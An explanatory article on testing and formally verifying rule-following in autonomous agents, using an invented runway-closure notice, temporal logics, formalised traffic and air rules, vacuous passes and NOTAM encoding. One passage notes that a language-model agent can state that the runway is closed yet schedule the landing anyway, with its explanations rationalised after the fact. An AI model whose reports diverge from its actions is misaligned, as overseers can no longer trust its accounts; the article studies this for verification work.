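# Testing and formal verification of safety properties in autonomous software agents

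## What has to be shown and the two ways to show it

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents make the high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft or a driverless car. Others work only with data, such as agents that cancel airline reservations, issue refunds or change code. Before an agent is deployed, someone has to show that it will follow its rules. The two main ways to do this are testing, which means running the agent and judging what it does, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that all behaviours of a program or model satisfy a stated requirement.

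With ordinary software, an engineer asks what the program does and when it does it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, argue that an agent also raises the question of why it chose as it did. An aircraft that lands on a closed runway because the closure message never arrived has a different fault from one that received the message and landed anyway, and the two faults need different repairs.

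### The runway example

Suppose a flight-planning agent assigns runways and landing times at an airport. An operational notice, called a NOTAM in aviation, is an official message that changes the rules or conditions for a limited time and place. One such notice closes runway 09/27 from 0800 to 1600 UTC every day, except for emergencies. The agent must not schedule a non-emergency landing on 09/27 for a time when the notice closes it.

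The example is invented, but the rule is an ordinary one, and it is less simple than it looks. Runway 09/27 is one strip with a name for each direction of landing, so landing on either "09" or "27" breaks the rule. The word "while" must refer to the time of the landing. An agent therefore breaks the rule if, at 0700, it schedules a landing for 0900, when the runway will be closed, even though the runway is still open at 0700.

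Once somebody has settled points like these, the rule becomes a *property*: a precise statement that each run of the agent either satisfies or violates. The *specification* is the set of properties the agent must satisfy. Judging a run requires a *trace*, which is a record of the run's states and actions in order. For agents that work through software tools, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace as the list of tool calls, with their arguments and results. Nobody can check what the trace omits. If the runway agent's log leaves out emergency declarations, a lawful emergency landing at 0900 looks the same as a violation.

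Checking only the outcome of a run can miss a broken rule. One of the airline rules that He and colleagues formalise lets the agent cancel a reservation only after a call has confirmed that the passenger has flown none of its flights. An agent that skips this check but happens to cancel an unflown reservation leaves the database in the same state as an agent that follows the rule. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives a similar case from question answering about code, where two runs on identical prompts reached identical final answers by different traces, so a check on the answer alone passes both.

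A test also needs a *scenario*, a description of the situation, actors and events in which engineers run and judge the agent. For example, at 0750 a flight asks to land at 0830, and a strong crosswind makes the only other runway unattractive. The test needs an *oracle* as well, meaning whatever decides whether the run passed. For the runway rule, a few lines of code can compare each scheduled landing with the closure hours and the emergency flag. For a requirement such as "the plan is sensible", there may be no such code, and *FM-Agent* (2026), a paper on automated reasoning about large programs, notes that oracles are generally difficult to construct automatically.

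### Safety properties and liveness properties

The runway rule is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every flight that requests to land with the same agent eventually receives a landing time.

A specification with only the first of these would be poor, because an agent that schedules no landings satisfies it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated air traffic controller that keeps the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. The paper proposes also specifying how busy the system must be, for instance by requiring it to grant take-off requests within a reasonable time.

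A finite record can refute a safety property but not a liveness property. Suppose the trace shows that the agent scheduled a landing on 09/27 for 0900, with no emergency. That step violates the safety property, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes that. Even if it cancels the landing a minute later, the rule as worded forbids the scheduling. (A rule that forbade only the landing itself would leave room for the correction, so whoever writes the property must choose which to forbid.) Now suppose the log ends at noon with one flight still waiting. However long the wait has been, the agent might have given the flight a time at the very next step, so the log does not refute the liveness property.

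*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops. A property P is a set of executions, and a program satisfies P if all its executions are in P.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
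- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An execution passes a point of no return when no continuation can satisfy P. The executions that never pass such a point form a safety property. The executions that either satisfy P or pass such a point form a liveness property, since any finite beginning either can still be completed to satisfy P or has already passed the point. Only the executions that satisfy P are in both sets. The division matters in practice because safety and liveness need different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as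 the number of flights ahead in a queue.

Engineers can get around the trouble with liveness by adding a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every flight receives a landing time within ten minutes of asking" is violated as soon as a flight has waited more than ten minutes without one. A run that has ended is also easier to judge than one that was cut off. If the agent shuts down with a flight still waiting, its last state repeats forever, so the flight never receives a landing time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the verification of language-model agents, accordingly treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluates it with a logic for finite traces, in which "eventually" means "before the trace ends".

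### Some runs or all runs

Testing observes some runs of the real system or of a simulation of it. Its great advantage is that the system tested can be the one that will operate, with all its faults, including those nobody thought of. Simulation gives up part of that advantage, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. That count includes only bugs the field test had already found, so it does not measure how many others both methods would miss.

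In the classic statement of testing's limits, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness must use the mechanism's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box.

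Taken alone, the remark is a little too strong. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, when a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Some parts of an agent are small enough for this. For example, a function that takes the minute of the day and an emergency flag, and returns whether 09/27 is available under the notice, has 1,440 × 2 = 2,880 possible inputs, which a laptop can test quickly. The whole agent cannot be tested this way, because its inputs include every sequence of requests, notices and weather reports. With a language-model agent, even testing every input once would not prove it correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that the same test case can produce different outcomes on different runs, and suggests pass criteria such as success on at least 95% of runs. Such a criterion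 describes many runs together, so it is not a property of a single trace.

Formal verification covers all the runs of a program or model, not only the observed ones. Model checking, a common form of it, does this by automatically and exhaustively exploring the reachable states. When the property fails, the tool can return a *counterexample*, a trace that violates it. However, the result holds only for what someone has modelled and specified.

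Dijkstra saw this limit too. In the same notes he addressed the objection that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, which no machine has. His answer was to state the properties that the proof requires of the machine and to claim no more than that. When he and his colleagues implemented ALGOL 60, they had made the mistake of letting the test "x = y" succeed when two numbers differed only in the last digit. As a result, a = b and b = c no longer implied a = c, so even a valid proof that relied on that step would have guaranteed nothing about a program running on that machine.

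Most of the assumptions that an agent's verification relies on are about the world outside the agent. Together, these form the *environment model*. In the runway example, they might be that the notice reaches the agent before 0800, that the clock is right and that every emergency arrives with its flag set. Luckcuck calls the difference between such design-time models and the real world the "reality gap", and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

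One response is to assume very little about the environment. Fisher, Dennis and Webster check the agent in an unrestricted environment and bring in facts about the world separately, where the argument needs them. This makes a proof of safety more robust, but it does not help with liveness, because if the environment can keep every runway blocked forever, no agent can guarantee that each flight eventually gets a landing time. At the other extreme, the model can be built from logs of real executions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues warn that formally checking such a model only establishes that the observed executions met the properties, which is all that testing would establish.

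### Verification and validation

Everything so far takes the specification as given. Engineers use *verification* to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether the specification is the right one. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Testing, analysis, inspection and demonstration can each serve either aim, so verification is not limited to formal proof, nor validation to testing.

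Suppose the runway notice gives a closure from 0800 to 1600 UTC, but the person encoding it reads those times as local, at an airport two hours ahead of UTC. The agent then avoids the runway from 0600 to 1400 UTC and sends aircraft to it for the last two hours of the closure each afternoon. It may still pass every test whose oracle uses the same encoding, and a model checker may prove that it never violates the encoded property. Dantas and colleagues call the result of such a proof false assurance. More computing power does not help, because the formula itself is wrong.

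Agents are particularly exposed to this kind of error because they take over work whose rules were written for people. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues point out that regulations rely on human capabilities and attitudes, and that the expected behaviour of a pilot or driver is often under-specified because any trained person is assumed to act professionally. For example, runway closure notices don't include a rule against landing on the taxiway beside the runway instead, but an agent's specification may need one.

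### What three kinds of agent expose to inspection

If Dijkstra was right that a convincing demonstration has to use the structure of the mechanism, then how convincingly we can demonstrate an agent's safety depends on how much usable structure the agent has. This varies greatly between designs.

A *rational agent*, or BDI agent (for beliefs, desires and intentions), has explicit beliefs, goals and plans that a person can read. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give a toy plan in which an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes it has money but no food, goes to a shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A similar plan for the runway agent would assign 09/27 to a flight if the agent has the goal of landing that flight at a certain time and believes the runway is open then. The program consults these beliefs when choosing its next step, so they are the reasons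 for what it does. Tools can check them exhaustively. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes how one such tool checks the actual code that the agent will run in operation for properties such as "the agent will eventually believe that it has reached the goal location".

Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify an agent's choices given its beliefs, not the real-world outcomes. They can show that the runway agent never schedules a landing when it believes the runway is closed, but the agent may still send a flight there if the closure notice failed to arrive. They defend this restriction partly because nobody has a perfect model of the world, and partly by comparison with people, whose conduct counts as safe if they competently make the safest choice on the information they have. This seems a sound way to separate bad decisions from bad information.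 An airport operator will also want to know whether the information is reliable, which requires further evidence about sensors and message links.

*Agents with neural-network components* do some of their work with functions fitted to data by training. A network might judge from a camera image whether a runway is clear, for example. Engineers can read every number in the network, but those numbers are not stated reasons for its judgment. Luckcuck finds these "sub-symbolic" components much harder to inspect than symbolic ones, which are built from explicit statements and rules, but better suited to tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules. Engineers can still ask precise questions about a network's inputs and outputs, such as whether two images that look identical to a person could be classified differently. Luckcuck advises keeping high-level decisions symbolic where safety is at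 stake, using networks only for the functions they suit, and designing the rest of the system to contain their errors.

*Language-model agents* go against the first part of that advice, since a large language model chooses the actions, usually calls to software tools. Ordinary methods still work on the parts around the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that engineers can unit-test the tools, memory and knowledge base, which are deterministic, whereas the model's output varies and offers only limited insight. How much engineers can examine in advance depends on the form of the agent's plan. Dantas and colleagues distinguish plans laid out as a graph of permitted steps, plans written as executable code, and plans that exist only as an interleaved record of thoughts, actions and observations. A graph or program can be analysed before the agent acts, but the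 interleaved record, which is the most common form, is produced only as the agent acts. In the system built by He and colleagues, the agent writes its plan in a restricted language, and the plan is verified before any tool runs. The model is stochastic and may depart from even a verified plan, so the system also checks each call during execution.

It is risky to read a language model's fluent explanations of what it is doing as one would read a rational agent's beliefs. A rational agent's belief that the runway is closed is part of the mechanism that selects its next action, but a language-model agent can write that the runway is closed and then schedule the landing. *MemeEconomy* (2026) studies language-model agents that choose memes to post under pressure to earn approval points, and that report a belief, a desire and an intention in each round. It treats the reports as behaviour to compare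 with the actual choices, not as a true account of the model's reasoning, because language models often rationalise after the fact.

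## Turning standing rules into properties that can be checked

Most of the rules that bind an agent are standing rules that legislators and regulators wrote for human pilots and drivers. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in automated vehicles many of these rules exist only implicitly, scattered through the software, and argues for stating them explicitly in one place. Engineers have to state a rule explicitly anyway if they want to test or prove that an agent keeps it, because both methods need a property to check.

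### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Engineers usually write such properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→) and adds operators that describe a run from the present step onwards:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
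- p U q, "p until q": p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true at some point.

Papers on road traffic often write G and F for □ and ◇. In this notation the runway rule becomes

□(schedules a landing on 09/27 → (09/27 is open at the landing time ∨ emergency))

and the requirement that every flight gets an answer becomes □(requests landing → ◇ receives a landing time). Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, call this second shape the response pattern and describe it as very common.

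They also quote a European railway requirement that suits the "until" operator. Once a safety system called the train trip has commanded emergency braking, nothing may revoke the command until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. An obvious translation is □(trip → (braking U (stopped ∧ acknowledged))). This is slightly too strong, because "until" also requires that the acknowledgement eventually happen. If the driver never acknowledges the trip, the brakes correctly stay on, but the run violates the formula. LTL's "release" operator suits such cases because it doesn't require the acknowledgement to happen.

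LTL describes the order of events but has no direct way to state a duration. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) attaches time bounds to the operators, so that ◇[0,10 min] p means "p within ten minutes". *Signal temporal logic* (STL) does the same for continuously varying quantities such as speed, and can also measure by how much a run satisfies or violates a property. Some rules can be translated from one of these logics to another. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system that checks driving actions proposed by a language model, using German traffic rules that other researchers wrote in MTL. The paper notes that conversion tools can rewrite such rules in a version of LTL for finite traces.

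### From a stop sign to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) translate a written rule in four steps. They first extract the rule from its legal sources, including court decisions, and then restate it in precise everyday language that lawyers can still review. Next they choose *predicates*, yes-or-no facts that a program can compute from recorded data. Finally, they combine the predicates into a formula.

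The German stop sign shows how this goes. The driver must stop and give way, which makes two clauses. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, leave giving way to separate priority rules and restate the other clause: before entering the intersection, the vehicle must stand still in front of the stop line for a minimum time. In their evaluation the minimum is three seconds, "standing still" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s, and the line counts as "in front" only when it is less than a metre away. The formula is, in words,

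□((passes the stop line ∧ at a stop sign ∧ ¬ traffic light working) → once □[0,3 s](stop line in front ∧ standing still))

where "once" looks backwards and means "at some earlier step".

The next step is to test the formula on traces whose correct verdict is already clear. It correctly passes a car that halts half a metre from the line for four seconds and fails one that rolls through at walking pace. Less obvious traces are more useful. A car that waits ten seconds a metre and a half short of the line, then drives on, violates the formula, and whoever set the one-metre limit should decide whether they meant that. On a road with two stop signs, a car that stops properly at the first and ignores the second satisfies the formula, because "once" covers everything back to the start of the trace. The paper rules this case out by assuming a single intersection in each evaluated scenario, but anyone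 who reuses the formula has to keep that assumption.

### The Rules of the Air as an agent's beliefs

Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, wrote 23 properties for the rational agent that makes the high-level decisions of a simulated unmanned aircraft. Some come from the UK's Rules of the Air, and others from interviews with experts about *airmanship*, the conduct people expect of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it. The logic used to write the properties extends LTL with operators for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. For example, B(p) means "the agent believes p".

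Three of the rules concern collisions. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. A commander must take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. And nobody may fly so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. All three became the same formula:

□(B(intruder aircraft) → ◇B(flight phase is emergency-avoid))

The property to be checked is that whenever the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched the aircraft to its emergency-avoid phase. The formula for this property does not include turning right, measures or distance. Those have to come from assumptions about the rest of the aircraft, which Webster and colleagues set out rule by rule.

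| Rule | What the translation assumes |
|---|---|
| Turn right when head-on | The route planner's avoidance route goes to the right, around the intruder |
| Take all possible measures | Changing the flight phase is the only thing this agent can do to avoid a collision |
| Do not fly dangerously close | The sensor detects every intruder and notifies the agent; the planner's routes avoid other aircraft |
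| Do not taxi without permission | The planner produces only routes with clearance, and the flight controls carry them out correctly |
| Check fuel before taxiing | The fuel sensor reports the current level, not an old one |

These assumptions matter because the formula is about the agent's beliefs. If the sensor misses an aircraft, even a run that ends in a collision satisfies the formula.

The translation also has no deadline. The rule against flying dangerously close is a safety property, but its translation is a liveness property, so an agent that waits a full minute after learning of the intruder has not yet violated the translation. A bound such as ◇[0,2 s] would fix this, but it requires choosing a time limit and using a logic with durations.

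A *faithful translation* permits and forbids exactly what the source text does, so a formula can be unfaithful by being too strict as well as too lax. One of the Rules of the Air forbids starting a flight to certain airports when the aircraft cannot reach them by radio and the forecast shows poor visibility or low cloud. In the translation, if these conditions hold while the aircraft waits at the ramp, it must *always* remain at the ramp. Under a literal reading, an aircraft held by morning fog could not leave for the rest of the run, even if the sky cleared an hour later. A formula that kept it there only while the conditions lasted would be closer to the rule.

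### Right of way as geometry

*Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, a NASA-supported project by Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, formalises a similar body of rules without referring to beliefs. Its definitions use only the positions and velocities of two aircraft and are written in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

The US regulation gives the right of way to the aircraft on the other's right when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude. If they meet "head-on, or nearly so", both must turn right instead, and an overtaking aircraft must give way to the one in front. The regulation does not define "converging". A 2012 formalization by Narkawicz and colleagues took it to mean that the distance between the aircraft is shrinking. Carreño and colleagues object that controllers would not call two aircraft converging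 if they will pass at a great distance. They require each aircraft to be ahead of the other, and the predicted miss distance to fall below a threshold. If s is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v its relative velocity, and neither changes course or speed, the closest approach comes at time

t = −(s·v)/(v·v)

and the miss distance is the length of s + tv.

Suppose one aircraft flies north at 200 knots, and another, six nautical miles east and four north of it, flies west at 200 knots. The first aircraft's position relative to the second is s = (−6, −4) and its relative velocity is v = (200, 200), so they are closest at t = 2,000/80,000 of an hour, or 90 seconds. Their separation is then s + tv = (−1, 1), a miss distance of about 1.4 nautical miles. The northbound aircraft must give way to the one on its right if the threshold is two nautical miles, but neither has the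 right of way if the threshold is one.

The researchers did not fix values for this threshold or for the angle that counts as "nearly" head-on. They proved their theorems, including one that two aircraft never both have the right of way, for all non-negative values. The proofs also revealed a problem in the text. Once one aircraft has crossed the other's path, either each is on the other's right or each is on the other's left. In the first case, a literal reading gives both aircraft the right of way. The new definition therefore grants right of way in converging encounters only while neither aircraft has crossed the other's path.

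Narkawicz and colleagues had proved properties of their version too, yet the two formalizations sometimes give the right of way to different aircraft. For example, when an aircraft on the right overtakes another at a slight angle, the 2012 definition gives the right of way to the overtaking aircraft, contrary to the regulation. Deciding which formalization matched the law took a close reading of the text and the opinion of aviation experts, because the proofs only established properties of the definitions themselves. Some cases remain open. A stationary aircraft, such as a hovering helicopter, has no direction of travel, so another aircraft can't be classed as meeting it head-on or overtaking it. Carreño and colleagues assume that in this case neither aircraft has the right of way and only the general duty of vigilance applies.

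### Vague terms

Webster and colleagues could translate "all possible measures" into a checkable property because their agent had only one measure available. For a more capable agent, someone would have to list the measures, and the list might never be complete.

Road-traffic law contains many imprecise terms, partly because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, as Maierhofer and colleagues note in their interstate paper. They argue that a vehicle that records its surroundings can apply more exact rules. For instance, they count traffic as congested when at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are moving at 10 km/h or less, and they define "slightly higher speed" as less than 20 km/h faster. In the intersection rules, a driver endangers another vehicle by entering its path less than a second before it arrives or less than half a second after it has left, or by making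 it brake noticeably at close range.

Each number changes what the rule demands. The safe following distance in the interstate rules is

d = v²/(2a) − v′²/(2a′) + vτ

where v and a are the following vehicle's speed and maximum braking, v′ and a′ those of the vehicle ahead, and τ is the reaction time. With the paper's values (a = 10 m/s², a′ = 10.5 m/s², τ = 0.3 s), two cars both travelling at 108 km/h need a gap of about 11 metres. Raise the reaction time to one second and the gap becomes 32 metres. The short reaction time may be fair for a computer, but most people would call an 11-metre gap at that speed tailgating. Even by this standard, only 63% of the recorded vehicles complied.

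Another remedy is to replace a vague duty with new rules. The company Mobileye replaced the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other with five rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The first is not to hit anyone from behind. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that these rules aim to keep a car from *causing* accidents rather than to avoid accidents. Maierhofer and colleagues add in their intersection paper that RSS has no basis in national law, so proving that a car follows it would not establish that the car drives legally.

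It seems best to leave the threshold unspecified where a proof allows it, as Carreño and colleagues did, because the result then holds even if people disagree about the value. The operator must still choose a value before the aircraft flies.

### Physical quantities

The Rules of the Air forbid flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission from the aviation authority. The rule against flying dangerously close to other aircraft gives no distance, so Webster and colleagues applied the 500-foot limit to other aircraft in flight as well, and formalised it in two ways.

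The 500-foot separation rule can be written as a property in two ways. In the first, the sensor raises an alert when the aircraft is in danger of coming within 500 feet of something, and an airborne agent that believes the alert must eventually enter the emergency-avoid phase. This formula doesn't include the distance. The second is □¬B(separation unsafe), which means the agent never believes that separation is unsafe. The environment model gives the agent this belief exactly when an intruder is less than 500 feet away. This version is much closer to the rule, but it needs a model that computes positions, headings and speeds.

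The more detailed model is less general. When a model contains only a sensor that reports "intruder" or "no intruder", the model checker can try both reports and cover everything the agent could learn from that sensor. The detailed model covers only the encounters programmed into it, in this case a single intruder approaching head-on. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail. Both of their formulas omit the exception for written permission, which makes them stricter than the law.

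### Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A driver at a red light must stop before the line, but may cross it to make way for an ambulance. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish such an *exception*, where a rule does not apply or another overrides it, from a *violation*, where someone breaks it. They write the exception into the formula with an "or", so that at a red light the car must either stop before the line, or have a priority vehicle behind it and cross. The formula works on recorded traces, but it permits crossing as soon as the ambulance is behind the car, whether or not the junction is clear, so other formulas have to check that the junction is clear.

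Adding an "or" for every exception soon becomes unmanageable because exceptions combine. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) call enumerating all such combinations cumbersome and often intractable.

*Defeasible deontic logic* keeps rules and exceptions apart. "Deontic" means that it has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, and "defeasible" that contrary evidence can defeat a rule. A paper on traffic rules in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) lists the ingredients: facts, strict rules, defeasible rules, "defeaters" that can only block a conclusion, and a superiority relation that says which rule wins. The runway rule would need two defeasible rules and one ranking:

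- r1: runway closed ⇒ landing forbidden
- r2: emergency ⇒ landing permitted
- r2 is superior to r1

If someone later exempts rescue helicopters, the engineer adds a rule and a ranking without changing the rest. The logic is also *sceptical*, meaning that when two rules conflict and neither is superior, it draws neither conclusion. This avoids contradictions, but if the engineer forgets the ranking, the logic doesn't determine whether an agent with an emergency may land. A checker such as the one Webster and colleagues used takes formulas in temporal logic, so somebody must still translate the result into that form.

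Some conflicts between rules appear only when several rules apply at once. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and running the automata in parallel to find rules that conflict.

A duty can also become impossible to meet. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines the RSS rule against hitting someone from behind. If the rule is written as an obligation to see to it that no such collision happens, it still applies when a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car, and no controller can then meet it. A better formulation, according to the paper, is an obligation not to *deliberately ensure* a collision. In this logic, nobody can deliberately ensure what would happen anyway, so the duty lapses when the collision is inevitable.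 But the new wording is much weaker. A car that recklessly makes a collision likely but not certain has not ensured one, so it complies.

### Duties written for a competent person

Several airmanship rules tell the commander to "pay attention" to something, such as instructions from air traffic control. Webster and colleagues translated this as □◇B(has polled air traffic control), meaning that the agent keeps polling its radio subsystem indefinitely. Polling is a reasonable substitute for attention in this design, though the formula does not limit the time between polls or require the agent to act on what it receives.

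They also had to write down rules that nobody would tell a pilot. For example, one property requires the agent to stop trying to complete its mission once it believes the mission is complete.

Other duties cannot yet be expressed as formal properties. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of requirements about what an operator of a certain skill could do, which they consider beyond present formal methods. A driving examiner applies a personal interpretation of the Highway Code that has not been written as a formula. It can also be unclear who holds a duty once the driver has become a passenger. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, by Chan, Li and colleagues, uses "directed" obligations, in which the person in charge of an event can differ from whoever carries it out.

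### When breaking a rule is the safe act

Webster and colleagues observe that deliberately breaking one of the Rules of the Air may sometimes be the safest course, and that doing so could count as airmanship. The formulas so far allow this only if somebody foresaw the case and wrote an exception.

Halder and colleagues rank an automated vehicle's rules by priority. In their example, a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the vehicle can either stay stuck behind it or cross the lane boundary to get past. The planner compares possible trajectories by the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties. A trajectory that hits something is the worst, however well it does on other rules. Among those that avoid a collision, the best one passes the car and then returns to the lane.

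STL is useful here because it measures the size of a violation. Adding up weighted violations is simpler, but suitable weights vary from one scenario to another. A strict ranking of the rules avoids this problem but usually requires solving one optimisation problem per rule. Halder and colleagues reduce these to a single problem by rounding each violation to a limited number of levels and packing the results into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. This rounding discards differences smaller than a level. A looser scheme, called a rulebook, lets some rules remain unranked, but may then leave the planner with several options and no way to choose between them.

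Ranking the rules makes compliance harder to judge afterwards. A trace shows that the car crossed the line, but an oracle can't decide whether crossing was right without the other trajectories that were available at that moment, and an ordinary log does not contain them.

### Properties that hold because nothing happens

An implication p → q is true whenever p is false, so the property □(p → q) holds on every run in which the trigger p never occurs, even if the agent would have broken the rule had p occurred. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*.

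Maierhofer and colleagues checked their interstate rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The rule that drivers in congestion must form a lane for emergency vehicles scored 100% because the situation never occurred in the recordings. The researchers take the score only as a sign that the formula raises no false alarms, and it is not evidence of good driving. They left out a rule about vehicles joining from a ramp because the recordings contained no ramps.

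Partial vacuity is easier to miss. In the intersection study, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign formula, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, so the roughly 10% that failed were at least about a fifth of those to which the rule applied.

Testers can detect vacuous passes by counting how often the trigger occurs and reporting the count beside the pass rate. If the count is zero, they have to construct the situation, as the intersection researchers did with hand-made scenarios for all of their rules. In model checking, the engineer can ask the tool to prove □¬p, which means that the trigger never happens, and hope for a counterexample, which is a run in which it does. If the proof succeeds, the original property was vacuous, perhaps because a predicate was misspelt or the environment model lacks the event. Webster and colleagues warn that if no intruder ever approaches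 head-on in a detailed model, the sensor never fires and the checker never examines the agent's response.

Theorems need the same care because a faulty definition can satisfy them. For example, "two aircraft never both have the right of way" would hold even if the definition never gave any aircraft the right of way. Carreño and colleagues rule out such a definition by also proving that, when two aircraft converge but not head-on, the one on the right has the right of way as long as neither has crossed the other's path.

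Counting triggers can mislead when the trigger is something the agent does. In the runway formula, the trigger is scheduling a landing on 09/27, which happens on any ordinary evening after the runway reopens. Even a thousand such landings don't test whether the agent respects the closure. Testers should instead report how many flights without an emergency asked to land on 09/27 while it was closed, because only those requests gave the agent an occasion to break the rule.

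## Encoding operational notices

Standing rules change slowly enough for engineers to translate them, debate the translation and verify an agent against it before the agent enters service, but operational notices, such as NOTAMs in aviation, arrive afterwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports more than 4 million NOTAMs a year, or about 11,000 a day, in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026). Most soon expire. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average validity of 8.1 days in a sample of 10,000 notices from 2024.

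Engineers can verify once that the agent obeys every notice of a certain form, then supply each notice as data. Writing a new formula and verifying the agent again for every notice would be too slow to keep up. The form needs room for everything that changes what the agent may do, including exceptions and any later notice that replaces or cancels the original. A person or program must then fill it in correctly.

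### The fields of a NOTAM

In the international format, the runway closure might look like this. The location codes are placeholders and the dates are invented.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Q | XXXX/QMRLT/IV/NBO/A/000/999/5130N00030W005 | Coded summary |
| A | XXAA | Airport |
| B | 2612070800 | Start: 7 December 2026, 0800 UTC |
| C | 2612181600 | End: 18 December 2026, 1600 UTC |
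| D | DAILY 0800-1600 | Schedule between start and end |
| E | RWY 09/27 CLOSED EXCEPT FOR EMERGENCY FLIGHTS | Free text |
| F, G | (empty) | Lower and upper limits, for notices about airspace |

The Q line begins with the flight information region, the block of airspace that contains the airport. The five-letter Q code follows. The two letters after the Q give the subject, and the last two give its condition. MR means runway, as in the FAA's *Appendix B. International NOTAM (Q) Codes*, and LT means a limitation. "IV" means the notice is relevant to flights under instrument and visual rules. "NBO" gives the notice's purposes, such as inclusion in pre-flight bulletins, and "A" gives its scope, an aerodrome. The line ends with vertical limits, here from the surface to unlimited, then a position and a radius in nautical miles.

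*Runway - closure*, guidance from the European air traffic management organisation Eurocontrol on generating runway closure notices automatically, always uses scope A, limits 000/999, the airport's reference point and a radius of five miles in this line. The runway designator, 09/27, and the exception for emergencies appear only in the free text.

The exception also changes the Q code. The code for a closed runway is QMRLC, but in a Eurocontrol mapping it applies only when the closure has no exceptions. Runways open only to military flights or subject to special conditions have their own codes, and other combinations get QMRLT. An agent that searched for QMRLC would therefore miss the notice in the runway example and treat 09/27 as open.

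### The digital form

A digital NOTAM records the same event as structured data in the Aeronautical Information Exchange Model (AIXM) format. Eurocontrol's *Coding scenarios* describes predefined scenarios for common situations, each with its own coding rules, so that software can check whether a notice is correct and complete.

Eurocontrol reserves the runway-closure scenario for complete closures, so the example belongs in *Runway usage limitation change*, under the heading "closed, except for". The runway's status becomes LIMITED, and the permitted flights go into an element of type RESERV, with "emergency" as a possible flight category. The runway and the exception now both have coded fields, but a program that looked only for the status CLOSED would still miss the notice.

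The coding rules settle some points that the runway example left to the engineer. A limitation on the whole runway needs a temporary record for each landing direction, so one for 09 and one for 27. Each record also includes a copy of any normal availability data, which means that software has to read all the availability entries and not stop at the first. For schedules, Eurocontrol adds these rules:

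- All times are in UTC, with no automatic adjustment for summer time.
- The first period in the schedule starts when the notice becomes valid, and the last ends when its validity ends.
- No period runs past midnight, so 2200-0600 becomes 2200-2400 and 0000-0600.
- A notice cannot mix types of schedule. With "daily 0900-1700 and each MON 1900-2300", it is unclear whether the runway closes once or twice on Mondays.

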